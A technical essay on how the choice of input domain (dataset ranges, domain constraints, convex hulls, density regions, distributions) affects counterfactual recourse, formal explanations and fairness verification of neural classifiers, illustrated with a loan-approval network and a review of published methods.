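The solver has proved that no counterfactual exists *within these ranges*. To conclude that none exists at all, the lender also has to show that nobody could have an income above 50.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, prove that a linear classifier gives everyone recourse if it uses at least one feature that people can raise or lower without limit, because a large enough change in that feature outweighs all the others. So if someone has no recourse under a linear classifier, there must be limits on every feature that person could change.

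Some of those limits are real. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two yes-or-no features: whether someone has applied before, and whether they are 60 or older. Both can only change from no to yes. The most accurate classifier rejects the 42 people who already have a yes for both, although 15 of them repaid their loans. Neither feature can change for these people, so it is correct to report that they have no counterfactual.

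### Permitted ranges in counterfactual tools

Ustun and colleagues use an integer program to find the change that minimizes a cost function within an "action set" of allowed changes. If the program has no solution, this proves that the person has no recourse within that set. They state that the result depends on the bounds, and they recommend loose ones for features such as income. With loose bounds, however, the recourse a model offers may be unrealistic, such as requiring an income of a million dollars. They expect an audit to expose such cases through their high cost.

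I doubt that their proposed cost measure would always do so.

 

Their measure is the largest percentile shift a person has to make in any one feature. Percentiles stop at 100, so raising an income to just above the largest in the data counts as the same shift as raising it to a hundred times that amount. For someone at the 95th percentile, either change is a shift of only 5 percentile points.

Their software also makes it easy to skip choosing bounds. The *actionable recourse* package sets bounds by default when the user passes it a table of features. *reachml*, the package for the method of Kothari and colleagues, infers them from the data. Its introductory example has three people, aged 19, 32 and 52, so the age range is 19 to 52. The example manually raises the maximum number of years since a person's last default from 21 to 100 and adds a rule that age must increase with the number of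 years since default. But it leaves the maximum age at 52. If the software enforces that limit, the number of years since the oldest person's last default can't increase.

The method lists every point a person can reach and runs the model on each one. It doesn't encode the network, so outdated hidden-unit bounds can't affect it. It returns "yes" if the model approves some reachable point, and "no" only if the list is complete and the model rejects every point on it. Otherwise it abstains.

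Kothari and colleagues recommend that audits for denied access use only indisputable constraints, such as physical limits and the encoding of categories. The largest income in a dataset is not an indisputable limit. Under indisputable constraints, a finding that someone has no recourse is correct whatever their circumstances, since those can only remove further options. They use "blindspot" for a method that misses existing recourse, but the definition takes the action set as given, so the false answer to the 88-year-old would not count as one.

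The same error can affect whole groups. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) uses a MILP solver to check whether anyone in a box of inputs has recourse under a linear classifier, and requires changed inputs to stay within the feature space. With a maximum income of 50, a program of this kind would certify that no one aged 80 to 90 can get a loan. It would report the same for people aged 91 to 95, whatever their income, because their age is above the maximum of 90 and can't decrease.

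Mohammadi and colleagues say their search for the nearest counterfactual has perfect coverage by design, meaning that it finds one for everyone. This is true if the ranges contain at least one allowed input that gets the other decision. The claim fails for the 88-year-old applicant, whose age can't fall. The printed procedure keeps doubling the search distance until it finds a counterfactual, so for this applicant it would never end.

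Numerical errors in the solver can also make a search fail. Mohammadi and colleagues tested networks of increasing depth on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. One version of their method found counterfactuals for 99.1% of people on average and another for 93.7%, although both should have reached 100%. The researchers suggest using the two versions to check each other.

DiCE, an open-source library for generating counterfactuals, gives no such guarantee. Its search methods include random sampling and looking up the nearest rows in the dataset, so a failed search doesn't prove that no counterfactual exists, even within the ranges. According to its documentation, the permitted range of each feature "defaults to the range inferred from training data". Users can set their own ranges, which an introductory guide to DiCE describes as one of the simplest ways to keep counterfactuals feasible.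 For users who have only the trained model, DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations without access to training data* shows how to enter the ranges by hand.

DiCE also treats out-of-range inputs unevenly. In an earlier version of *explainer_base.py*, the validity check raises an error if a category doesn't occur in the dataset, but it checks the range of numerical features only if the user has supplied permitted ranges. With the default ranges, it would reject an applicant from a country not in the dataset but accept a 93-year-old.

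### Checks before and after solving

Before explaining a prediction, a program can test the input by fixing every feature at its actual value, leaving out the condition that the prediction differs, and asking the solver for a solution. The input passes if a solution exists and its score matches the network's. The 93-year-old fails because there is no solution, and the 97-year-old with outdated bounds fails because the solver returns 1.5 while the network returns −2.5. The query is fast because no feature can vary. What to do when an applicant fails, such as rejecting the application or widening the ranges, is a separate decision.

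This test covers only one input. The 40-year-old passes it even when the maximum age is 99 and the bounds are out of date, since both scores are 30. The software therefore has to recalculate the bounds whenever a range gets wider. It can enforce this by storing the ranges with the bounds and rejecting the bounds for any domain that extends beyond those ranges.

After solving, the program should run the actual network on every counterexample and counterfactual. For example, for a refused applicant aged 97 with an income of 50, a search using the outdated bounds finds that any income above 58.5 is enough, but the network requires more than 62.5. Running the network on an income of 59 gives a score of −3.5, which reveals the error before the applicant acts on the advice.

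If a search finds nothing, the analyst has no input to test but can repeat the search with wider ranges to see whether the answer changes. Ustun and colleagues use a similar comparison to find out why some people in a credit-card dataset had no recourse. They ran audits with a feature first fixed and then free to change, and traced the problem to an indicator of whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. They suggest replacing it with an indicator of recent defaults, which people can change by waiting.

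For a feature such as income, it is more informative to search for the smallest value that would change the decision, up to a generous limit. For the 88-year-old, searching the wide range of 10 to 500 returns an income just above 54, and the applicant can judge whether that is attainable. If the search had found nothing, the accurate report would be that no income up to 500 is enough at this age.

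## Combinations that the ranges allow but reality does not

A box contains every combination of in-range values, including some that no real person could have. Suppose the lender also records how many years each applicant has worked, and these values run from 0 to 60. With ages from 17 to 90, the box contains a 17-year-old with 40 years of employment. If nobody starts work before 16, about 40% of the rectangle formed by these two ranges is impossible.

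Impossible inputs can change an explanation. A second, simpler classifier rejects only applicants who are under 25 and have worked for more than 15 years. It approves an applicant aged 40 with 20 years of employment, and over the box the explanation is {age}, because a 40-year-old is approved regardless of years worked. If the years are fixed at 20 and the age is free, the solver finds a counterexample aged 20, which is impossible because that applicant would have had to start work at birth.

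The lender can remove this counterexample by adding a rule to the domain:

years employed ≤ age − 16

Under this rule, anyone with more than 15 years of employment is over 31. The classifier therefore rejects no possible applicant, and the explanation is empty. The contrastive explanation {age} also disappears.

### Adding rules to the domain

A rule of this kind is a domain constraint. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, define sufficient explanations under such constraints for classifiers with yes-or-no features. They treat the classifier as a partial function with no value for impossible inputs. A set of feature values is then sufficient for the prediction c if every possible input with those values has that prediction.

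To compute these explanations with existing software, they replace the classifier with one that predicts c for every impossible input, so no impossible input can be a counterexample.

Giving impossible inputs the other prediction, as a lender might in order to refuse impossible applications, makes every violation of a rule a counterexample, so the explanation has to fix enough features to prevent all violations. Gorji and Rubin compare the options on a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from a head injury. Without any rules, the explanation for one patient had four conditions. It had three under the rule that each categorical feature has exactly one value, and more than 20 when impossible patients got the other prediction.

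The three-condition explanation specifies the patient's age group. The four-condition explanation excludes two other age groups, so it applies to patients in any of the remaining five. Gorji and Rubin return both under the rule because the first is shorter and the second covers more patients.

In a MILP encoding, a rule is an extra constraint. For a one-hot employment feature with k categories, the rule is the linear equation x₁ + … + xₖ = 1, which excludes a person with two types of employment at once. The rule that every husband is married becomes husband ≤ married, where both features are 0 or 1.

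As with narrower ranges, adding rules can't make the smallest explanation longer. But it can increase the number of explanations. Gorji and Rubin explained a decision tree's prediction for one finished game of noughts and crosses. They found 8 explanations without rules, 11 with the rule that no square holds both symbols, and 46 when they also added the rule that the players take turns.

### Mining rules from the data

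Somebody has to know a rule before adding it. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extract rules from the dataset automatically and use them for both kinds of explanation. A set S is sufficient under the rules if

for every x in D: if x agrees with v on S and satisfies every rule, then f(x) = c.

For a contrastive explanation, the input that gets a different prediction must also satisfy every rule. The deletion algorithm stays the same, because the rules only add constraints to each query.

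The extraction works as follows:

1. Remove the column of predictions from the dataset.
2. Choose a feature and one of its values, and treat this value as the thing to predict.
3. Find a short combination of other features' values that predicts it without exception in the data.
4. Record the rule, block it and search for another.
5. Repeat for the other values and features, up to a chosen limit.

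The third step uses a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies all the required logical conditions and as many optional ones as it can. Blocking a rule also blocks its rearrangements. For example, "if married and male, then husband" excludes the same people as "if male and not a husband, then not married", so the method needs only one of them.

Yu and colleagues divide numerical features into four to six intervals. They could not find the employment rule itself, but they could find a consequence of it, such as "nobody aged 17 to 29 has worked for more than 15 years".

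They tested the method on 62 versions of 24 datasets. On three of these datasets, the average sizes of the smallest explanations for a neural network with binary weights changed as follows:

| Dataset | Sufficient, no rules | Sufficient, with rules | Contrastive, no rules | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| COMPAS | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
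| Lending | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

Contrastive explanations became longer because many of the shorter ones relied on combinations of feature values that no real person could have. For example, changing a husband's marital status to "divorced" also requires changing his relationship from "husband".

Some of the reduction in sufficient explanations comes from rules about single features rather than combinations. A rule of size one has no "if" part and excludes a value of one feature, so it works like a narrower feature range. These rules made up 41% of the rules that helped to shorten explanations for the neural networks on COMPAS, 36% on Lending and 10% on Adult.

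The rules also reduced the average time for a sufficient explanation of a neural network from 196 to 152 milliseconds, but increased the time for a contrastive one from 179 to 199. Yu and colleagues write that sufficient explanations became faster for all three kinds of model they tested, but their average for boosted trees rose from 80 to 82 milliseconds. Mining the rules took up to 30 seconds on 59 of the 62 datasets and up to 50 minutes on the others. It would take about 700 sufficient explanations of a neural network, each 44 milliseconds faster, to make up for 30 seconds of mining.

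The choice of domain also affects how well other tools score. Yu and colleagues checked whether the features that SHAP marks as supporting a neural network's prediction are sufficient for it. The features were sufficient in 59% of cases without the rules and 95% with them.

An explanation should come with the rules it depends on. Yu and colleagues find these by removing rules one at a time and keeping only those without which the explanation is no longer sufficient. The result is a minimal set of rules, so a reader who doubts one of them can see whether it matters to the explanation.

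### Redundant explanations

*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints*, by Cooper and Amgoud, shows how quickly the number of explanations can grow when the domain includes constraints. Their example is abstract, but it can be restated as an exam in which a student answers 20 questions and passes with at least 10 correct answers. The dataset has one feature for each answer and one for whether the student passed, and the classifier uses only the pass feature.

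When the domain is the box, a student who answered all 20 questions correctly has one explanation, {passed}. When the domain also includes the pass rule, any 10 correct answers guarantee a pass and therefore the prediction. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 of the 20 questions, so the student then has 184,757 explanations, and all except {passed} consist of features that the classifier ignores.

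To remove the redundant ones, Cooper and Amgoud compare explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs that share an explanation's values. They define three types:

- A *coverage-based* explanation is sufficient, and no other sufficient set for the same input covers everything it covers and more.
- A *minimal* coverage-based explanation also has no feature to spare.
- A *preferred* coverage-based explanation is one chosen from each group of minimal ones with identical coverage.

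In the exam example, {passed} covers every student who passed, while any set of 10 correct answers covers only some of them. All three definitions therefore exclude the 184,756 redundant sets.

Coverage works less well for numerical features. Suppose a classifier uses only age and approves everyone aged 25 or over. Under the employment rule, an applicant with 20 years of work must be at least 36, so both {age} and {years employed} are sufficient explanations for the 40-year-old applicant. {age} covers 40-year-olds with anything from 0 to 24 years of work, while {years employed} covers people of many ages with exactly 20 years of work. Neither group contains the other, so both explanations remain, even though the classifier never uses employment. An explanation with intervals would solve this, because "aged 25 or over" covers everyone who has worked for 20 years.

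The definitions also require more computation. Checking that a set is sufficient takes one search for a counterexample, which is co-NP-complete. Checking that no other sufficient set has larger coverage is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder. This second check must rule out every rival set, and ruling out each one may require a search through the inputs. With n features, finding a coverage-based explanation takes up to n of these harder checks, and making it minimal takes up to 2n additional ordinary solver calls.

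### Explaining over a sample

To reduce the computation, Cooper and Amgoud check only the rows of a dataset or some other sample. A set of features is then sufficient if every row that matches the explained instance on those features has the same prediction. This requires only the network's predictions for the rows, without a solver or access to the network's weights.

With m rows and n features, checking a set takes time proportional to m·n, and finding an ordinary sufficient explanation takes time proportional to m·n². For the Adult data, with 48,842 rows and 14 features, m·n² is about 10 million. The bound for a coverage-based explanation is m²·n², or about 470 billion, so even a polynomial-time method can be slow on a large sample.

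Restricting the domain to the dataset's rows rules out impossible combinations if the records are correct, but it also excludes almost everyone outside the dataset. Suppose only one past applicant had an income of exactly 52, a 40-year-old whom the original loan network approves with a score of 22. Over the records, {income} is a sufficient explanation for the approval, because no other row shares that income. If only one applicant was 88, with an income of 45 and a score of −9, then {age} is likewise a sufficient explanation for that rejection.

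An 88-year-old with an income of 52 applies. The first explanation implies approval and the second implies rejection. The score is 52 − 44 − 10 = −2, so the first explanation is false for this applicant.

Two explanations derived from a sample can apply to the same input but imply different predictions. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of explaining that a mouse is a mammal because it milks its young, and that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. Both explanations apply to a platypus, which milks its young and lays eggs. Explanations that cover the whole domain can't conflict in this way, because the network gives each input only one prediction. Cooper and Amgoud call this absence of conflict coherence, and prove that all their sample-based explanations lack it.

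### Regions drawn around the data

A domain between the box and the set of dataset rows would include people who resemble past applicants without duplicating them. Researchers who optimise over trained models have compared several such domains. For example, they train a model to predict a wine's quality from its chemistry, then use a solver to find the chemistry with the highest predicted quality. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, report that most earlier work restricted the inputs to a box.

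In real wines, higher acidity goes with lower pH. But when Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022) optimised a neural network over the box of feature ranges in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, the solver proposed a wine with high acidity and high pH.

The simplest alternative is the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the rows. A point x lies in the hull if there are weights wⱼ, one per row xʲ, such that

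x = Σ wⱼxʲ, Σ wⱼ = 1 and every wⱼ ≥ 0.

These constraints are linear, so a MILP solver can use them directly. The hull also satisfies every linear rule that all the rows satisfy. If each past applicant has years employed ≤ age − 16, so does any weighted average of them. The hull would therefore give the correct empty explanation for the classifier that rejects only young people with long careers, even if nobody had written the rule down.

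The hull can still include regions with no data, such as the space between two separate groups of rows. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) handles this by dividing the data into clusters and using a separate hull for each.

Other methods estimate where the data are dense. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around most of the rows, and this boundary can curve and leave holes. An isolation forest is a set of many trees, each of which splits the data at random values until every point is alone. A point in a sparse area tends to be alone after a few splits. Shi and colleagues exclude a point if any tree isolates it within five or six splits.

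They compared these domains on seven mathematical functions whose true minimum is known. For each function, they generated 10 datasets of 1,000 noisy points and trained three models per dataset, which makes 210 problems. The baseline was the box from min-max scaling. This table shows how much of the distance between the baseline's result and the true minimum each domain removed on average:

| Domain | Distance removed | What the solver has to handle |
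|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 43.9% | Linear constraints, one weight per row |
| Ellipsoid fitted to the data's mean and correlations | 46.2% | One quadratic constraint |
| One-class SVM | 62.1% | A sum of exponential functions |
| Isolation forest | 73.0% | Linear constraints, one on/off variable per end point of each tree |

The SVM was by far the slowest. On one function with four features, it used nearly the whole one-hour limit on each of ten problems with a linear model and finished only two. Most problems with the hull or the isolation forest took under two seconds.

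Shi and colleagues centred each dataset on the true minimum, which helps the density methods because any domain that keeps the solver near the middle of the data would do well. They therefore repeated the test without the points around the minimum, and the isolation forest still gave the best result in 14 of 21 combinations of function and model.

Schweidtmann and colleagues tested the hull against the SVM on eight two-dimensional datasets. On a banana-shaped dataset, the best point in the hull lay outside the curved band of data, and the network's prediction there was wrong by 8.52, compared with 0.11 when the SVM set the boundary. The hull also did badly on a simple square with a few stray points outside it, where its error was 2.14 and the SVM's was 0.07. A hull, like a dataset range, has to include every outlier. On three of the eight datasets, the two methods had almost the same error.

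These errors measure how well a model predicts reality, not how well an explanation describes the model. A solver can compute exactly what the loan network outputs for a 17-year-old with an income of 100, even if the lender has never had such an applicant. The comparisons are useful here because they show how closely each domain follows the data, but they don't measure the length or accuracy of explanations.

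Not every method from this field suits a proof, either. *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded* (2022) mentions penalising inputs by their distance from the data instead of forbidding them. An optimiser can weigh a penalty against a better prediction, but a proof requires a domain that definitely includes or excludes each input.

### Real people outside the domain

All these domains can exclude real people, and even the employment rule does. Pupils in Britain could leave school at 15 until 1972, so a 70-year-old may have worked for 55 years, one more than the rule allows. For this applicant the constraints contradict each other, so the explanation may be vacuous.

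Mined rules are more doubtful, because nobody has to judge them plausible. Yu and colleagues illustrate their method with six rows from a simplified version of Adult, and one of their example rules is that a man who is "not in family" must be separated. The only such man in the six rows is separated, but the rule excludes every bachelor who lives alone.

Real datasets are larger, and Yu and colleagues found that the average rule held for about 99.1% of the rows held out from rule mining, but they extracted an average of 2,116 rules per dataset. If the average rule fails for 0.9% of rows, rows violate about 19 rules on average. The violations probably cluster in unusual rows, so many rows may violate none, but the paper doesn't give the share of rows that satisfy every rule. That share matters more than the accuracy of single rules, since a person has to satisfy all of them to be in the domain.

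Yu and colleagues' proofs also assume that the explained row satisfies the rules, but they describe no check for this in their experiments. If some test rows violated a rule, the explanations for those rows could be short only because they were vacuous. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that mined rules may fail on unseen data, and suggest testing them on more rows and discarding the inaccurate ones. This can't guarantee that the remaining rules hold for people in neither dataset.

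They reply that leaving out the rules is also an assumption, because an explanation over a box treats every combination as possible, which is almost never true. This argument is strong when applied to contrastive explanations, since a single impossible person is enough to produce a useless one. It is weaker for sufficient explanations because impossible inputs, as with fractional ages, can add unnecessary features but can't make the explanation false. Leaving out real people, however, can make the explanation false for those people.

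Each domain risks these two errors to a different degree:

| Domain | Impossible inputs it may include | Real people it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Any impossible mix of in-range values | Anyone with a value outside its range |
| Box with mined rules | Combinations that no rule forbids | Also anyone with a combination missing from the data |
| Convex hull | Points between separate groups | Also people with unusual combinations of ordinary values |
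| Density region | Fewer, if the boundary fits well | Also rare people, including some in the dataset |
| Rows of the dataset | None, if the records are correct | Almost every new applicant |

A setting in the SVM controls how many people in the dataset it excludes. Schweidtmann and colleagues let it exclude up to 3% of the rows. Shi and colleagues don't report how many rows their isolation forest excludes, but a row has to pass the test in every tree to be included.

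A margin can reduce these exclusions, as it can for a range. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes an enlarged hull that allows solutions slightly outside the data. A smaller domain can also leave the problem with no solution. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026), which uses the convex hull, notes that this happens if no point in the hull meets the learned constraint. A lender's search for a counterfactual in a hull could fail in the same way.

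### Applications that people make up

Applicants can enter combinations of values that no real person could have. Suppose a flaw in a network leads it to approve everyone under 25 who claims more than 15 years of employment, whatever their income. A 22-year-old who falsely enters 16 years would get the loan. A solver with the employment rule will never find this flaw, because the rule excludes inputs that no honest applicant could submit.

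Yu and colleagues mention a related weakness of LIME and SHAP, which is that attackers can make them produce misleading explanations by exploiting inputs unlike the real data. A developer could exploit a box in the same way by training a network to reject certain impossible applicants, which would add features to the explanations of real applicants, as happened with {age} at the start of this section.

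The lender therefore needs different domains for different questions. To tell an honest applicant what decided the loan, it should exclude combinations that are certainly impossible. To find out whether anyone can cheat the network, it should include everything the form accepts. If the form refuses any entry with more years of employment than the rule allows, the solver can use the rule for both questions. The 70-year-old who left school at 15 then can't apply without help from a member of staff, but the lender will learn that the rule is wrong.

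## What a property verified over dataset ranges establishes

An explanation concerns one applicant at a time, but the lender may also want to prove something about all of them, such as this:

The network approves every applicant with an income of at least 56.

This is true over the dataset ranges, where the lowest score such an applicant can get is 56 − 45 − 10 = 1, at age 90. It is false over the wide ranges, because an applicant aged 100 with an income of 60 has h1 = 10 and h2 = 5, which gives a score of 10 − 10 − 10 = −10.

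### Proofs and counterexamples

A property proved for every input in a box holds for every real applicant inside it, even though the box also contains applicants who can't exist.

A counterexample shows that the property fails somewhere in the box, but the input may have a combination of values that no person could have. Someone has to check this before concluding that the network mistreats anyone. For example, a verifier would refute the claim that the classifier that rejects only young people with long careers approves everyone, although it rejects no possible applicant.

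As with explanations, a proof stays valid when the ranges shrink, and a counterexample stays valid when they grow. Neither is guaranteed in the other direction. With an income of 56, the loan network approves a 91-year-old (score 0.5) and rejects a 93-year-old (score −0.5), but the proof covers only ages 17 to 90, so it doesn't apply to either applicant.

The lender can often prove the property beyond the dataset ranges. Over the wide ranges, the lowest age with an income of at least 56 and a score of at most 0 is 92. The property therefore holds for every age below 92 and every income from 56 to 500. This result no longer depends on the highest age or income in the records.

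### Fairness on tabular data

Researchers who verify networks on tabular data often check fairness. A network is individually fair with respect to a protected feature, such as race or sex, if changing that feature alone never changes the decision. A verifier tests this by encoding two copies of the network, giving both the same values for every feature except the protected one, and searching for a pair of inputs that lead to different decisions.

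In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) ran such searches on 25 networks trained on three datasets: a Portuguese bank's marketing records, German credit records and the Adult census data. They took the feature ranges from the training data. For weekly working hours in Adult, they give a range of 1 to 100, although the largest value in the file is 99.

When Biswas and Rajan gave a solver the whole problem at once, it settled only one of the 25 networks within 30 hours. Their program, Fairify, divides the domain into boxes by cutting long feature ranges into pieces, which gives 510 boxes for the bank data, 201 for the German data and 16,000 for Adult. Within each box, it removes the hidden units that it can prove are always off, then runs the solver for up to 100 seconds. If the solver fails, Fairify also removes units that stayed off for 1,000 random inputs and whose values look small enough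 to ignore. A proof obtained after this second removal covers only the reduced network, which Biswas and Rajan suggest the developer could use in place of the original.

Fairify found counterexamples for 19 of the 25 networks within half an hour each. With an hour each and smaller boxes, it found counterexamples for three of the remaining six. It left the other three undecided and proved no network fair over its whole domain. Biswas and Rajan describe the 19 networks as verified, meaning that the solver reached an answer.

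One counterexample refutes the property, however little of the domain the solver has examined. In the half-hour run, Fairify settled at most 4.63% of the boxes for the Adult networks. It settled all 201 boxes for two of the German credit networks. One of these had counterexamples in 195 boxes, and impossible inputs would be unlikely to explain so many. The other had counterexamples in only two boxes, so it might well treat every real person fairly.

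Biswas and Rajan's printed counterexample is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and differ only in a protected feature. Both have education code 9 and education number 14. In the Adult dataset, both features describe level of schooling, and each level has one code and one number. If the codes follow alphabetical order, as they do in much software, 9 stands for a bachelor's degree and 14 for a master's, so no row in the dataset would match either person. The box that contains them combines ten education codes with six education numbers, so at most six of its 60 combinations are possible. A domain constraint linking the two features would exclude the impossible ones.

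*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) verifies the same kind of property and assumes that every continuous feature lies between 0 and 1. A footnote equates an age of 53.5 in the Adult dataset with a scaled age of 0.5. Since 53.5 is halfway between 17 and 90, the dataset's youngest and oldest ages, the paper's "entire input space" almost certainly includes only ages in that range.

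The program by Urban and colleagues halves boxes along the features that are not protected. It stops splitting a box when the network can make only one decision there, or when few enough hidden units are undecided for an exact analysis to be practical. It sets aside any box that reaches a minimum size before either happens. In their example, a small network decides on credit from the amount requested and the applicant's age, both scaled. The program proves that age doesn't affect the decision for amounts up to 0.54 and finds that it does from 0.54 to 0.75. It sets aside amounts from 0.75 to 1, about which they draw no conclusion.

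The part of the domain set aside grows quickly with the size of the network. On Adult, with sex as the protected feature, the program completed the whole domain for a network with 10 hidden units, but at most 37% of it for one with 40, even when given up to 13 hours. Restricting the domain helps more than using a smaller network. For a network with 1,280 hidden units, the program completed none of the full domain in 13 hours. When Urban and colleagues restricted the domain to single, white, privately employed blue-collar workers aged up to 53.5, the program completed over 99.9% of it in about seven minutes.

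*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) also splits the domain only where necessary. It calculates output bounds for each value of the protected feature. It certifies a box if the bounds show that both values give the same decision throughout, and falsifies it if they show that the decisions always differ. Otherwise it halves the box along the feature with the largest product of range width and estimated effect on the output. A wide range caused by one outlier therefore also affects which feature it splits first.

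Their worked example is a hiring network with an interview score *s* from 1 to 5, a gender *g* (0 for women, 1 for men) and *y* years of experience from 0 to 5:

h1 = ReLU(2s + 0.5g + 1.2y)

h2 = ReLU(−0.2s + 0.7g + 0.4y)

output = 0.2·h1 − h2

The program certifies that gender makes no difference for interview scores of 4 and 5, but this result depends on limiting experience to five years. With an interview score of 4 and 12 years of experience, the network's output is 4.48 − 4 = 0.48 for a woman and 4.58 − 4.7 = −0.12 for a man. A positive output is a favourable decision, so the network would accept her and reject him, even though 4 is one of the certified interview scores.

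### Percentages of a box

Kim and colleagues describe their certified rate as the percentage of individuals whom the network provably treats fairly. The rate is a share of the input domain, which equals the share of people only if every combination of values is equally common. They state this assumption and say that their method extends to other distributions. Urban and colleagues, who report the biased share of the domain, state the same assumption and say that their method also extends to other distributions.

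A group's share of the input domain can differ greatly from its share of the dataset. In the Adult experiments of Urban and colleagues, white people aged up to 53.5 make up 8.3% of the domain but most of the dataset.

These percentages also change with the ranges. Suppose the lender treats age as the protected feature and asks at which incomes a change of age alone could change the decision. Over the dataset ranges, the network approves a 17-year-old with any income above 18.5 and a 90-year-old only with an income above 55, so age matters for the incomes in between:

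| Domain | Incomes at which age matters | Share of the income range |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset ranges | 18.5 to 55 | 41% |
| Dataset ranges plus one income of 1,000 | 18.5 to 55 | 4% |
| Wide ranges | 10 to 120 | 22% |

Adding one rich applicant to the records cuts the biased share from 41% to 4%, although the network treats everyone else exactly as before. Using the wide ranges triples the width of the biased interval but almost halves its share.

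The percentage of the domain certified also depends on how feature types are handled. In the hiring example, Kim and colleagues count 30 combinations of score and experience. Twelve have a score of 4 or 5, so they report that 40% of the domain is certified. Their printed formula instead multiplies the widths of the ranges. The scores from 4 to 5 have a width of 1 out of 4, so the formula would give 25%. Counting is correct for whole-number features, and multiplying widths is correct for continuous ones.

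### Monotonicity

Lenders may also want to prove monotonicity, for instance that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. The loan network has this property for all incomes and ages, because income enters h1 with a positive weight, h1 enters the score with a positive weight, and income affects nothing else. An analyst can see this from the signs of the weights without assuming any ranges.

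By contrast, a limit on how fast the score changes holds over the dataset ranges but not over the wide ranges. Within the dataset ranges, each additional year of age lowers an applicant's score by at most half a point. Above the age of 95, an additional year can lower it by 2.5 points.

Min-max scaling preserves the order of values, so it can't make a monotonic network non-monotonic. But it changes rates. If the ages in a dataset span 73 years, a rate of half a point per year becomes 36.5 points per unit of scaled age.

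Trained networks usually have both positive and negative weights, so the argument from the signs of the weights seldom works for them. When it doesn't, a verifier has to compare two copies of the network, as it does for fairness, and its result holds only over the input ranges it used.

### Aircraft and images

Some verification problems have input ranges with better support than a dataset's extremes. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, and its 45 neural networks are a standard benchmark for verifiers. Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The angles run from −180 to 180 degrees, which is a full circle. The distance runs up to 60,760 feet, or ten nautical miles, and the speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. These limits come from the system's design, since the networks replace a large table of advice that engineers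 had computed over a fixed set of distances, angles and speeds. A proof over these ranges covers every situation for which the engineers designed the table. The engineers can determine from the design, without collecting more data, whether an aircraft can meet a situation outside these ranges.

Work on image classification usually takes a small neighbourhood of one image as the domain, as Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. An analyst can intersect this region with the valid pixel range. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, this lowers its upper limit from 1.08 to 1. Without this step, a proof still covers every valid image in the region, but a counterexample might have pixel values outside the valid range.

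The limits on each pixel are certain, but each proof applies to only one photograph, so Ren and colleagues had to pose 500 separate verification problems for their tests. The lender's single proof over dataset ranges covers a far larger domain, but those ranges are only a guess about future applicants.

### Probabilities instead of "every input"

A property that must hold for every input fails if a single input violates it, however rare that input is. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) instead calculates the probability of a violation when the inputs follow a given distribution.

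Their program splits the input space into boxes and calculates output bounds for each. If the output bounds prove that the property holds throughout a box, the program adds the box's probability to a lower bound on the probability that the property holds. If they prove that the property fails throughout the box, it subtracts the box's probability from an upper bound. It keeps splitting the undecided boxes, starting with the most probable, until the lower and upper bounds are tight enough to answer the question.

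The boxes may be unbounded, so the lender doesn't have to name a maximum income. Suppose the lender has a model of the applicants with incomes of at least 56, and it gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Age | Income | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 | 56 to 100 | 96% | Always approved |
| Up to 90 | Above 100 | 3.5% | Always approved |
| Above 90 | 56 or more | 0.5% | Undecided |

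The network therefore approves at least 99.5% of these applicants, and splitting the last box would narrow the remaining gap.

In exchange, the lender needs a distribution that it trusts and that lets the program calculate the exact probability of any box. Boetius and colleagues list several suitable kinds, including distributions with independent features and Bayesian networks, which describe each feature's distribution given the values of a few others. They can account for linear rules, such as the one on years of employment, by dividing the probability that both the property and the rule hold by the probability that the rule holds.

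The bounds are certain only if the distribution is correct. If 3% of these applicants are really over 90, the 99.5% guarantee may be false. A model estimated from the lender's records might assign zero probability to ages above 90, since the records contain none. The program would then report that the network approves 100% of the applicants, because the distribution would exclude the same ages as the dataset range.

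Probabilities also allow a different kind of fairness test. Boetius and colleagues object that a network can satisfy individual fairness trivially by not receiving the protected feature. Urban and colleagues note that such a network could still use an applicant's ZIP code as a proxy for race. Boetius and colleagues therefore verify demographic parity, which compares approval rates between groups. A common requirement is that the disadvantaged group's rate be at least 80% of the other group's. This test can detect the effect of ZIP codes only if the distribution correctly describes where the members of each group live.

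So far the method works on small problems. In one benchmark derived from Adult, every feature except sex is unbounded. The program took a median of 4 seconds on the problems that an older program, FairSquare, could also solve, while FairSquare took 44 seconds. Boetius and colleagues built a harder benchmark from the income task of Ding and colleagues, with one to eight features, and solved seven of its eight problems within an hour. They also calculated how often ACAS Xu networks violate a safety property when inputs are distributed uniformly. Like the rates of Kim and colleagues, the result is the share of the input box where the property fails, so it does not measure how often a violation would occur in flight.

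### What to report

A reader can judge a verification result only with a description of its domain. For the lender's property, the description could be as short as this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Score above 0 for every applicant with an income of at least 56 |
| Ranges and units | Age 17 to 90 years, income 10 to 100 thousand |
| Source of the ranges | Smallest and largest values in the lender's records |
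| Scaling | None |
| Feature types | Both continuous in the solver, although the form records age in whole years |
| Domain constraints | None |
| Network | The one in use, with no units removed except those proved to be off |
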